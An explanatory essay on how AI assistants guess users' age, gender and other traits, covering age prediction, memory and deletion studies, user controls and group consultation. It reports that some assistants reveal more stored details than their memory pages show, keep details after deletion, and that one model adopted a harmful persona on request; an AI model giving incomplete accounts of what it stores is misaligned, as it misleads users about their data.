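OpenAI has commercial reasons both for and against classifying users as minors. It can't show ads to accounts it classes as minors', but it needs a way to identify minors if it is to offer adults more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI indefinitely postponed a planned erotic mode in March 2026, after its advisory board had unanimously opposed it. Some members expected minors to get around the protections.

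An independent test in October casts doubt on both the age guess and what follows from it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the August launch. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, and takes some funding from AI companies. Testers registered some accounts as belonging to adults and used them over many days. None of these accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

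Test accounts lack the long history that the system uses, so they may be harder to classify than real ones. But OpenAI had promised to use the safer default when information was incomplete.

Correctly guessing that a user is a teenager does little good if the protections then fail, and the institute also found problems on accounts that were in the teen version. ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder on new accounts produced no alert to the linked parent. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

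### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic's consumer app has no teen version, and users confirm that they are at least 18 when they sign up. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, dated May 2026, the company disables an account if it detects signs that the user is a minor. It restores the account if the user passes an age check by Yoti, another outside company, using a selfie, an ID or Yoti's own app. Yoti tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

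An adult misjudged as a minor can keep using ChatGPT with some restrictions but is locked out of Claude. This greater harm raises the c/(b + c) threshold for acting on a guess, so Anthropic should want stronger evidence before it acts, and it will then miss more minors. The advantage of a lockout is that Anthropic doesn't have to decide how an assistant should treat a 15-year-old in every conversation.

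Claude still has to respond sensibly to minors whom Anthropic hasn't detected. Anthropic's constitution tells it to adjust its responses if there are explicit or implicit signs that a user is a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions based on indirect or inconclusive evidence. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (March 2026) found that Claude did this inconsistently. Testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 on accounts registered with false ages. Claude often asked how old they were before discussing mental health or sex, and if they dodged the question, it treated them as teenagers. But similar prompts only sometimes led to an age check, with no clear pattern, and starting a new chat removed any restrictions. Claude also kept talking to users despite substantial evidence that they were minors.

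Common Sense Media finished testing on February 25, so its results don't show how well the account checks described in May work. It rated Claude a moderate risk overall and praised its handling of crises within a conversation.

The test also exposed a conflict between giving users control and protecting minors. Claude keeps a profile that can include the user's age, and users can edit or delete it. Common Sense Media values this for privacy but notes that a teenager who deletes their age may get less restricted answers. Nobody is worse off if the salary seeker deletes "probably a woman", but letting users correct a guessed age without proof would let minors avoid the protections the guess is meant to trigger.

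### Laws and lawsuits that push companies to guess

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

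These duties depend on what the operator knows, so the law doesn't require anyone to estimate ages and could even discourage companies from doing so. It is unclear whether a prediction that is 60% certain counts as knowledge. A company that has already moved an account into a teen category would struggle to deny that it knew.

A second California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, would replace some inferred ages with stated ones. As enacted in 2025, it requires operating systems, starting in January 2027, to ask for a user's age during account setup and to pass an age bracket to apps. A parent or child can still enter a false age.

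Lawsuits create more pressure to guess a user's age, because plaintiffs can argue that a company should have realized it was dealing with a child. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes seven suits over psychological harm in 2025. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how chatbots affect children, and a wrongful-death suit over a teenage boy's suicide.

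Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI has responded that it built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The cases are at an early stage, but they show that introducing age prediction doesn't end a company's legal risk, since a company that advertises protection can be sued for deception if the protection fails.

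In *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, OpenAI asks policymakers to go further and require AI providers to offer age-appropriate experiences, using age checks that preserve privacy. Such a rule may appeal to OpenAI partly because it would bind competitors that currently avoid the expense. It would also move the decision about whether to check ages from companies to lawmakers.

### How many people would a good system misjudge?

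Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 5% are minors. Its system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. These invented rates give the following result:

| | Flagged as a minor | Treated as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million minors | 4.5 million | 500,000 |
| 95 million adults | 4.75 million | 90.25 million |

Just over half of the people the system flags as minors are adults, even though it judges 95% of adults correctly. The service has 19 adults for every minor, so the 5% of adults the system misjudges outnumber the minors it correctly flags, even though it catches most minors.

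Suppose the company makes the system stricter, so that it catches 98% of minors but wrongly flags 10% of adults. The number of missed minors falls from 500,000 to 100,000, while the number of wrongly flagged adults doubles to 9.5 million. The company restricts about 12 more adults for each additional minor it protects. A company that defaults to the teen version when unsure is in effect judging that protecting one minor is worth inconveniencing many adults. That may well be right if the danger is a suicide and the inconvenience is a refused roleplay. It is harder to defend if a wrong guess shuts someone out of a service they use for work.

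Allowing appeals reduces the harm, but adults have to hand over a photo or an ID to verify their age. If half of the 4.75 million misjudged adults in the first example do so, about 2.4 million regain full access. The rest stay in the teen version, some because they don't want to share a photo or an ID.

OpenAI's January announcement and its help page give no error rates, only the admission that age prediction "is not perfect". The best available figure is second-hand, from The Decoder, which relays that the system at times took about 12% of minors for adults and that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. That would mean about 12 million minors treated as adults, though the rate may have changed since March. There is no comparable figure for adults mistaken for minors. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September. If roughly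 100 million of them were minors, wrongly flagging even 5% of the adults would affect about 45 million people.

OpenAI does not report accuracy by group in these documents either, and the signals give some reason to expect it to differ between groups. An adult who has returned to school may discuss the same subjects as a teenager. New users have less history for the system to draw on, whatever their age.

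The appeal can also be harder for some adults than for others. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a face, including one from Yoti, and found that error rates were almost always higher for women than for men. An adult who is misjudged as a minor needs an ID, which some adults don't have. A 19-year-old is much more likely to need one than a 50-year-old, because an estimate that is two years too low puts a 19-year-old under 18.

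### What makes age special?

The law already treats people differently at 18, for example in which contracts they can make. A company that looks for minors is applying a line that legislatures drew, but it would have to draw its own to adjust its answers to ethnicity. Equality law also allows more distinctions by age, although, as the Tinder case shows, a business can't simply charge older adults more.

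Age also differs from other traits because everyone's age changes. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976) to explain why laws that disadvantage older people get less scrutiny than those that discriminate by race. Old age, it wrote, "marks a stage that each of us will reach". The same reasoning applies to youth. Someone restricted at 15 gets full access at 18, so over a lifetime everyone can have the same treatment. But a woman who receives lower salary figures because of her sex won't stop receiving them as she gets older.

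This supports having an age line but gives much less guidance on how to treat users below it. Legislatures did not write the Under-18 Principles, and OpenAI groups 13-year-olds with 17-year-olds. A gay 17-year-old who can't talk to his parents may need franker information about sex than a cautious assistant would give a 13-year-old. OpenAI's commitment not to talk down to teenagers is meant to prevent an assistant from treating him like a 13-year-old, but a single age category makes that commitment harder to keep.

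Protection is a weaker reason for treating age differently than it first appears. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the usual argument that teenagers' brains are still developing and they can be particularly vulnerable, but it also notes that adults can form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. In *Johnson Controls*, the employer lost despite its good motive. Someone could also defend a lower salary figure as protective.

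Age differs from traits such as gender because it affects who is entitled to make a choice. The law lets parents and others decide some things for a 14-year-old because it presumes that a 14-year-old can't yet judge the risks alone. It makes no such presumption about an adult woman negotiating her pay. A protective purpose can therefore justify overriding the minor's preferences but not the woman's, even if the assistant has guessed both traits correctly.

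Appeals also work better for age than for most traits, because a birth date is fixed and a document can prove it. The user learns of the guess and has to contest it only once. By contrast, nobody tells the salary seeker that a pronoun may have lowered the figure she was given. But appeals tend to correct only the errors that put adults in the teen version, because most minors who pass as adults have no reason to complain. A company that judged its system by complaints would hear mostly from those adults and might loosen the system until it missed far more children.

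### Does the argument extend to mental distress?

If the need for protection were enough to justify inferring a user's age, an assistant should also try to identify adults in crisis, who can be at greater risk than most teenagers. To some extent it should. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts from users of any age. When someone writes that they want to die, offering a helpline may save their life, and does little harm if they were joking.

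Moving the account into a restricted version would be very different. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 out of every 100 million users. A system with the same accuracy as in the first example would correctly flag 135,000 of them and wrongly flag about 5 million other users, or 37 for every correct flag. Distress also doesn't end on a known date, as being a minor does, and no document can disprove it. A user who wanted the label removed would have to convince a company that they were well, and in the EU the label would be health data.

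People might also stop confiding in an assistant if what they said on a bad night could change their account. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, models turned one painful episode into a standing rule about the user, which suggests that people would have reason to worry.

Forgetting can also be dangerous. In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude refused to give information about harmful substances to testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking, then provided it in a new chat. A safety note that carried over for a few days could have prevented this. Such a note would be easier to defend than a permanent category if it affected only dangerous requests, expired by itself and was visible to the user. Visibility is the hardest condition to meet, because a user who can see and delete the note can remove the protection when they most need it. A parent can hold that control for a 14-year-old,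 but an adult has no one in that position unless they have chosen someone.

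## How much can users decide for themselves?

Most adults have the best claim to control what an assistant guesses about them. A user knows her own gender, health and first language, so she can spot a wrong guess that a provider would need more data to detect. She, not the provider, also bears the loss if a guess leads the assistant to recommend asking for a salary that is $10,000 too low.

Users also differ in how they want an assistant to use their inferred identity. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who asked a chatbot what to wear to a party and got dresses, because it had classed him as a woman. He did not object to stereotypes as such and would have welcomed one that fitted him. Someone else might find even a fitting stereotype insulting. A setting that each user controls could satisfy both people,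 whereas a single rule set by the provider would disappoint one of them.

This is a good argument, especially on matters of taste. But it assumes that users can find out what an assistant has guessed about them and have a way to change it.

### What ChatGPT wrote down

Saved memories are the easiest part of an assistant's picture of a user to examine because they exist as text. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data through the GDPR right of access and donated it. The data from 65 of them contained a total of 2,050 memories.

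ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without the user asking it to remember or forget anything. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's assurance that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

Users may have wanted some of the memories that ChatGPT saved unprompted. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so if a user wrote "I'm vegetarian" and hoped ChatGPT would save it, that memory would count among the 96% classed as unprompted. Still, most users weren't choosing what to save and had to read the list afterwards to see what was on it. That was at least feasible with about 32 memories per person.

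The researchers used GPT-4o to label the memories. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing sensitive data. More than half of the participants had at least one sensitive memory, most often about health, although OpenAI had said in its documentation that ChatGPT should not proactively remember such details. These figures are rough, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The 28% is also probably too low as a legal matter. Every memory relates to an account holder, so all 2,050 would arguably be personal data under *Nowak*.

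GPT-4o also found psychological insights in 52% of the memories. Most concerned wishes and goals, but one recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as grounded in what users had said. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes ChatGPT's earlier memories. When the researchers counted only the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63%. Word overlap misses paraphrases, so they also used GPT-4o to classify how well each memory was supported. It classified 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

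The list therefore held mostly stated traits. That makes it more likely to be accurate, but a user who read it would learn little about her inferred identity. If she found the note "preparing for a job interview", she would have nothing to correct, and couldn't tell what the model might conclude from it about her age or income.

OpenAI has changed the system since Dash and colleagues collected their data. Its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that draws on many conversations to keep ChatGPT's picture of the user up to date. Users can read and correct a summary of that picture. The percentages above describe the earlier product, but the new process relies even less on explicit requests, so users probably initiate a smaller share of memories now.

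The change also altered the controls. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains of losing a feature that worked as a "lightweight configuration layer" and was a big reason to stay with ChatGPT. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the old list, but it could withdraw that option too.

### Which guesses people accept

Monteiro and colleagues studied the kind of inference that a list of memories mostly leaves out. Their software extracted facts from each participant's exported ChatGPT history, drew inferences from them, and linked each one to the messages behind it. In 90-minute sessions, the 18 participants explored the results, then rated six inferences that had stood out to them and up to six more that the software had picked as especially sensitive.

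Participants' average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of them accurate. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Of the 215 inferences, 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 were uncomfortable even though participants considered them accurate. These 15 included one related to a participant's gender identity and another that exposed unpublished research.

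Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (a comfort score of 1.7) than with intrusive inferences they expected (3.2). They might have minded some of these guesses less if they had known in advance what an assistant could infer.

Participants gave several reasons for rejecting an inference. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Another had made a single request, which the software treated as a lasting habit. A third had pasted in a job description, and the software attributed a detail in it to the participant. The participants had typed or pasted all this material themselves, but to get a task done rather than to describe who they were.

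Participants rated their comfort with the company running the assistant using an inference at 3.75 on average, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. They found inferences about relationships less acceptable than inferences about interests, whoever used them.

Monteiro and colleagues use the ratings and interviews to propose separate controls for three stages. When the system guesses a user's identity, the user should be able to see the evidence and accept or reject the guess. Once the system has stored the guess, the user should be able to correct it, restrict its use or let it expire. Before it goes to another company, the user should approve the recipient and the purpose. The researchers acknowledge that so many decisions could become a burden.

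The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people who dislike profiling may be less willing to upload their chat history to a research tool. The researchers' software made the inferences, and ChatGPT might make different ones.

### What each control reaches

ChatGPT has some of these controls. The table compares them with the four acts: guessing a user's identity, letting the guess change an answer, storing it, and using it for another purpose.

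| Control in ChatGPT | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the memory summary or the sources listed under an answer | Nothing directly, though it reveals some stored details and some influences on the answer | All four acts |
| Correcting or deleting a remembered detail | Storage, and later answers that would have used the detail | Copies in chats, files or emails, and new guesses |
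| Switching memory off | Storage of new memories, and their use in later answers | Past chats, and guesses within a conversation |
| Choosing an unpersonalized temporary chat | Storage, and the effect of existing memories on the answer | Guesses from the chat itself |
| Stating a trait or preference | The answer, if the model follows the statement | Whatever else the model infers from the message |
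| Turning off ad personalization or model training | Another use of the data | Guessing, answering and storing |

None of these controls stops the model from guessing at a user's identity as it reads a message. The list of sources doesn't reveal the guess either. It might show the salary seeker that an answer drew on an old chat containing her reference letter, but not that the model had guessed she was a woman.

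Even controlling what ChatGPT stores takes some work. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved detail to delete the memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then remove any copies from the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. If a user switches memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from the chats that remain. Limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations continue even when memory is off.

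Users sometimes share these controls with someone else. A parent can manage memory on a linked teenager's account, and an employer can manage it on a workplace account. An employee who wants the assistant to forget a health problem may therefore depend on her employer, who may be the person she most wants to keep it from.

### Why deletion does not stop a fresh guess

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how well memory controls work. In June and July 2026, they gave invented personal details to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika, then asked about each detail. In ordinary conversations, where they didn't ask the assistants to remember anything, direct questions revealed more of the details than the assistants' memory pages showed, by an average of 21 percentage points. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude.

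The researchers then deleted everything and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini, although a few details appeared in Gemini's answers to indirect questions. The researchers had chosen unusual details, so the correct answers are unlikely to be lucky guesses. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, which might explain some of ChatGPT's correct answers. The low rates for Claude and Gemini suggest that providers can make deletion much more reliable.

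One reason deletion fails is that a fact leaves traces in later messages. In an example from Ohrimenko's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user says that they live in Paris, and the assistant acknowledges it. Deleting those two messages isn't enough, because the city can still be inferred from later replies. Ohrimenko proposes a system that records which messages were in the model's context when it wrote each reply. If the user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply that depended on it, directly or through other replies.

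Thorough deletion can remove much of a conversation. If the model receives the full history before each reply, deleting the user's first message from an eight-message conversation would also remove all four of the assistant's replies. Ohrimenko's system therefore gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages, so that fewer replies depend on any one of them.

Users can't easily tell whether a deletion has worked. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) points out that when an assistant denies remembering something, it may have lost the information or may only be avoiding the subject.

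Even perfect deletion would not stop the assistant from guessing again if the salary seeker pasted in the same reference letter tomorrow. A standing instruction such as "never assume I'm a woman" might help, but the assistant would have to store it, and the instruction is itself a clue to the user's gender.

### Showing users the guess

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tried a more direct approach, using probes to read a chatbot's guesses about a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status. They displayed each guess beside the conversation, with the model's confidence as a percentage. A user could set a trait, such as gender to "male", and the software would steer the model's activations to match and regenerate the answer.

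Nineteen people used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six exchanges, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, the guesses were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants strongly wanted to see the guesses, rating this 6.1 out of 7, although five also found it uncomfortable.

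The controls helped participants find unequal treatment for themselves, which is some of the best evidence for giving users control. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and was sad that the best setting didn't match who she was. When a participant planning ten days in the Maldives set his socio-economic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days, a bias the researchers had not anticipated.

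The experiment used Llama 2, a now outdated model, and most participants were students or researchers. Chen and colleagues also assumed they could change each trait separately. Holmov and colleagues later found that changing one guess often changes others, so a user who selects "male" may change more than the model's guess about gender. Anyone building such a dashboard would also have to choose which of many possible guesses to display.

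A dashboard would let the salary seeker see whether her gender lowers the figure. But if she can get the higher figure only by setting her gender to male, she has to pretend to be someone else to receive the advice a man gets automatically. She could use that as a workaround, but the provider should still correct the model.

### Rewording the message

Dash and colleagues propose protecting users before a message reaches the assistant. Their prototype, Attribution Shield, predicts the memory that a message could produce, warns the user if that memory is sensitive, and suggests another wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

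The researchers tested about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the new versions revealed less about the user, and human annotators found that 87% to 91% still produced a useful answer. These are promising results from a small test, but some questions need personal details. One participant asked about diabetes and described her weight, symptoms and high blood-sugar result. Without those details, she could have received only general information.

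Attribution Shield mainly removes the link between the user and the subject, but it leaves the subject itself and may leave her dialect or level of English. It also has to infer sensitive information before it can warn her about it, so she has to trust whoever runs the tool as well as the assistant's provider.

### How far can an instruction override the default?

A user may care more about how an assistant behaves than about what it infers. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tested whether models keep following style instructions through a long conversation. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns about finance, medicine, mental health or entertainment. Each model went through the conversations three times, once with an instruction to be helpful but distant, without empathy or flattery, once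 with an instruction to be sarcastic, and once with no instruction. Another model scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

In the first third of the conversations, the instruction to be distant lowered empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points compared with no instruction. Later the models became warmer and more human-like again, and the gap from their default style shrank by 15% to 28%. They returned towards the default about twice as fast in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment. The sarcastic style faded much more in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, but hardly at all in Gemini.

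Reani and colleagues call the return to warmth "affective default lock-in". That term seems too strong, since the instruction kept more than 70% of its effect. They also tested older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions for longer. The results still matter because they placed their instructions in the system prompt, which usually has more authority than a user's request. They therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how much control users have.

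The study did not test instructions about identity, where users may have less control. Someone who asked for a distant assistant will notice if it becomes affectionate and can repeat the instruction. But someone who asked it to ignore their gender can't tell from the salary it suggests whether it has stopped doing so. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that such instructions often fail.

Users should not be able to override every default. When Reani and colleagues asked for a psychologically harmful persona, GPT-4o-mini refused in all 100 trials and Gemini complied in all 100. A provider can reasonably block that request while letting users choose a neutral tone.

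### The cost of correcting a guess

Users cannot object to a guess they can't see, so legal rights to withhold consent or correct a record are of little use to the salary seeker. When users can see a wrong guess, correcting it often means disclosing the truth. One of Chen and colleagues' participants pointed out that a person with a low income might not enjoy having to select "low" on a dashboard. If the assistant wrongly assumes that a user is straight, the user may have to choose between accepting worse advice and telling a company their sexual orientation.

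An "unknown" option would avoid this, but it may not work as well, since Neplenbroek and colleagues had less success steering models towards no information than towards a stated identity.

### When refusal gives something away

Even refusing to disclose a trait can reveal something. Suppose that 10% of users have a certain illness. Sixty per cent of them turn off a setting that lets the assistant use health information, compared with 15% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 60 people with the illness and 135 without it turn the setting off. The chance that someone who has turned it off is ill is therefore

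60 / (60 + 135) ≈ 31%

This is about three times the average. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever people with a trait are more likely to hide it.

Having the setting off by default would help. Most people in both groups would probably leave it off, so an account with the setting off would reveal little. People who turned it on might stand out, but they would at least have chosen to share the information. Forbidding providers from drawing conclusions from privacy settings would protect users more, but users can't enforce such a rule on their own.

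### Choices that affect other people

In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, some of the inferences participants saw came from another person's use of the same account. That person had not agreed to the analysis, and the participant got a profile that was partly about someone else. People also tell assistants about their partners, children and colleagues, who have no settings to change.

One user's consent can also make guesses about other users more accurate. If half of a service's users state their gender, the provider can train a classifier on their messages and apply it to the other half. The provider could then guess a person's gender more accurately even if that person had refused to state it.

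A user's refusal to share conversations for a company's research affects other people too. If the women most worried about discrimination refuse, the company has less data to find a problem that affects all women, and its records might understate a salary gap.

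## How could the groups affected take part in the decision?

Someone who writes to an assistant in African American English can turn off memory, delete every chat and refuse to share anything for training. The model will still associate her dialect with certain jobs and schools, because it learned those associations almost entirely from text by and about other people. If a provider corrects the model, every speaker of the dialect benefits, including those who never complained. This is the main reason to give groups a say as well as their individual members.

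### Whose interest is it?

*Group Privacy* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, distinguishes "their" privacy, the sum of the members' individual rights, from "its" privacy, which would be a right held by the group itself. Floridi has compared most of us to sardines. The net is meant for the shoal, so protecting a sardine means protecting the shoal. The GDPR gives rights only to identifiable people. If a company learned that speakers of a dialect tend to have low incomes, and kept no names, it would hold nobody's personal data until it applied the pattern to someone.

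Salomé Viljoen reaches a similar conclusion in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) without giving groups rights of their own. Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company collecting her data vertical, and the relation between people who share a feature horizontal. In one example, a company uses pictures of one man's tattoo to train software that later helps police identify another man as a gang member. The first man's consent does not protect the second. Viljoen therefore wants public institutions to weigh everyone's interests in the data, which might sometimes lead them to favour collecting more of it, for example to find out whether women receive lower salary figures.

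These accounts work best for groups whose members know they belong. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Sandra Wachter argues that the law should also protect groups that exist only as an algorithm's categories, such as people who scroll at a certain speed, because people can't see or control their membership. But these groups have no association or spokesperson. People who leave out "the" and quote a reference letter, for example, won't organize the way women can around the salary gap. A regulator or a randomly chosen panel would have to represent such groups.

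### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how participants voted on short statements and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements, which the organizers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered offensive or irrelevant. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, then scored each statement:

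score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement that 90% of one group and 50% of the other supported would score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.723. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but only if the software puts its members in a group of their own. Suppose 5% of participants speak a dialect, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 and passes. If they formed a third group, the statement would score zero because nobody in that group supported it.

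Huang and colleagues could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. According to Anthropic's blog post on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organizers considered recruiting through networks such as Black in AI, but chose a sample that was representative by age, gender, income and region. That is a reasonable way to write rules for everyone, but it includes too few people from a small group to learn much about what that group wants. A group that makes up 2% of the population would supply about 20 participants.

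Neither the 21 sample statements nor the 75 principles that came out of the public process mention guessing a user's identity, though the principles do ask the model to be impartial, protect privacy and adapt to people with disabilities. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) also reprints the company's own list, which comes closer to the subject by favouring the response with "the fewest assumptions about the user that are unsupported by the dialogue". The public list has no equivalent, probably because people seldom propose rules about something they can't see happening.

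The public's principles still seem to have helped. In all nine categories tested, a model trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list. It also performed about as well on language and mathematics. But the bias test consists of questions about people described in short passages, so it doesn't measure whether the model treats its own users more equally.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in later models, the one encouraging respect for disability rights. If Anthropic had adopted them all, it would have faced the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the winning principles also govern the answers given to people who disagreed with them.

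In August 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, to judge examples instead of general rules. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI reports that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The company used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec, but did not check the final drafts with participants.

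OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it didn't. OpenAI clarified that ChatGPT may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. It put off allowing erotica for adults until it had better safeguards. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

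That last proposal is the closest the exercise is known to have come to addressing the use of people's traits, and OpenAI was probably right to overrule the public on it. Participants judged single answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that they weren't asked to consider wider social effects. One tailored leaflet can look harmless even if a campaign that sends out a million versions could do harm.

The exercise does not seem to have asked about inferred identity directly. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the 12 principles behind the requests, which include fairness, but none deals with guessing who the user is. In one published example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid employing them without getting sued. This tests whether the assistant helps a user discriminate against other people, rather than whether it discriminates against the user.

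*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between crypto technology and AI, concludes that companies do not seem to have meaningfully adopted such efforts. Part of the trouble may be that the questions don't require trade-offs. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents drafted general policies on behalf of invented people and agreed at the earliest possible moment. Their disagreement lasted only when they had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. People might likewise all agree that an assistant should be fair, so it would be more useful to ask second-language writers whether they would accept an occasional wrong guess about their English in return for clearer explanations.

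### Legal routes that don't need an invitation

The GDPR requires a company to assess the impact of data processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Under Article 35(9), the company must seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate". In guidelines adopted in 2017, EU privacy regulators advised companies to record their reasons for going ahead against those views or for not seeking them. But a company can limit consultation to protect its commercial interests, and it doesn't have to publish the assessment, so a group may never find out that it could have been consulted.

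Article 80 is stronger. It lets a user authorize a nonprofit to complain to a regulator or go to court for her, and lets each EU country decide whether nonprofits can also act without anyone's authorization. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that a German consumer association acting without authorization did not have to name anyone affected, and that identifying a category of people could be enough. Letting nonprofits act without authorization suits inferred identity, because users who don't know about a guess about their identity won't ask anyone to challenge it. However, the nonprofit must be active in data protection, which might exclude an association of migrants or dialect speakers unless it worked with a privacy group.

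A discrimination case can also proceed without an individual victim. In *Feryn* (C-54/07, 2008), the director of a Belgian garage-door installer said publicly that it would not hire "immigrants" because customers didn't want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although it could not identify a rejected applicant, and the Court held that the statement was direct discrimination. An equality body might try the same with the results of paired messages. The comparison isn't perfect, since the company discouraged people from applying by announcing its policy, while a salary gap in a model's answers can't discourage anyone until it is made public.

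American law relies more on lawsuits. California's rules on privacy risk assessments, in force since January 2026, allow businesses to consult consumers or advocacy groups but don't require it. In a class action, one person can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action for about 1.5 million female employees because local managers had decided pay and promotion separately. Users of an assistant might have a stronger case for suing as a group, since the same model advises all of them.

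Users who sue over an assistant's guesses about their identity would face other obstacles. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a list of suspected terrorists and criminals. The US Supreme Court held that only those whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages for this in federal court. A guess that stays in an assistant's memory may therefore give users no basis to sue there. Many consumer contracts also require users to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, which rules out class actions.

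### Who speaks for a group?

An organization can claim to represent people who have never heard of it. This matters under the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires governments to consult disabled people through their representative organizations. The committee that monitors the treaty distinguishes organizations *of* disabled people, which disabled people lead, from organizations *for* them. The two kinds can give different advice. Lorcan Kenny and colleagues surveyed the UK autism community for a 2016 paper and found that many autistic adults preferred the word "autistic", while professionals more often chose "person with autism". A company that consulted only professionals might have taught its assistant a phrase that many autistic users dislike.

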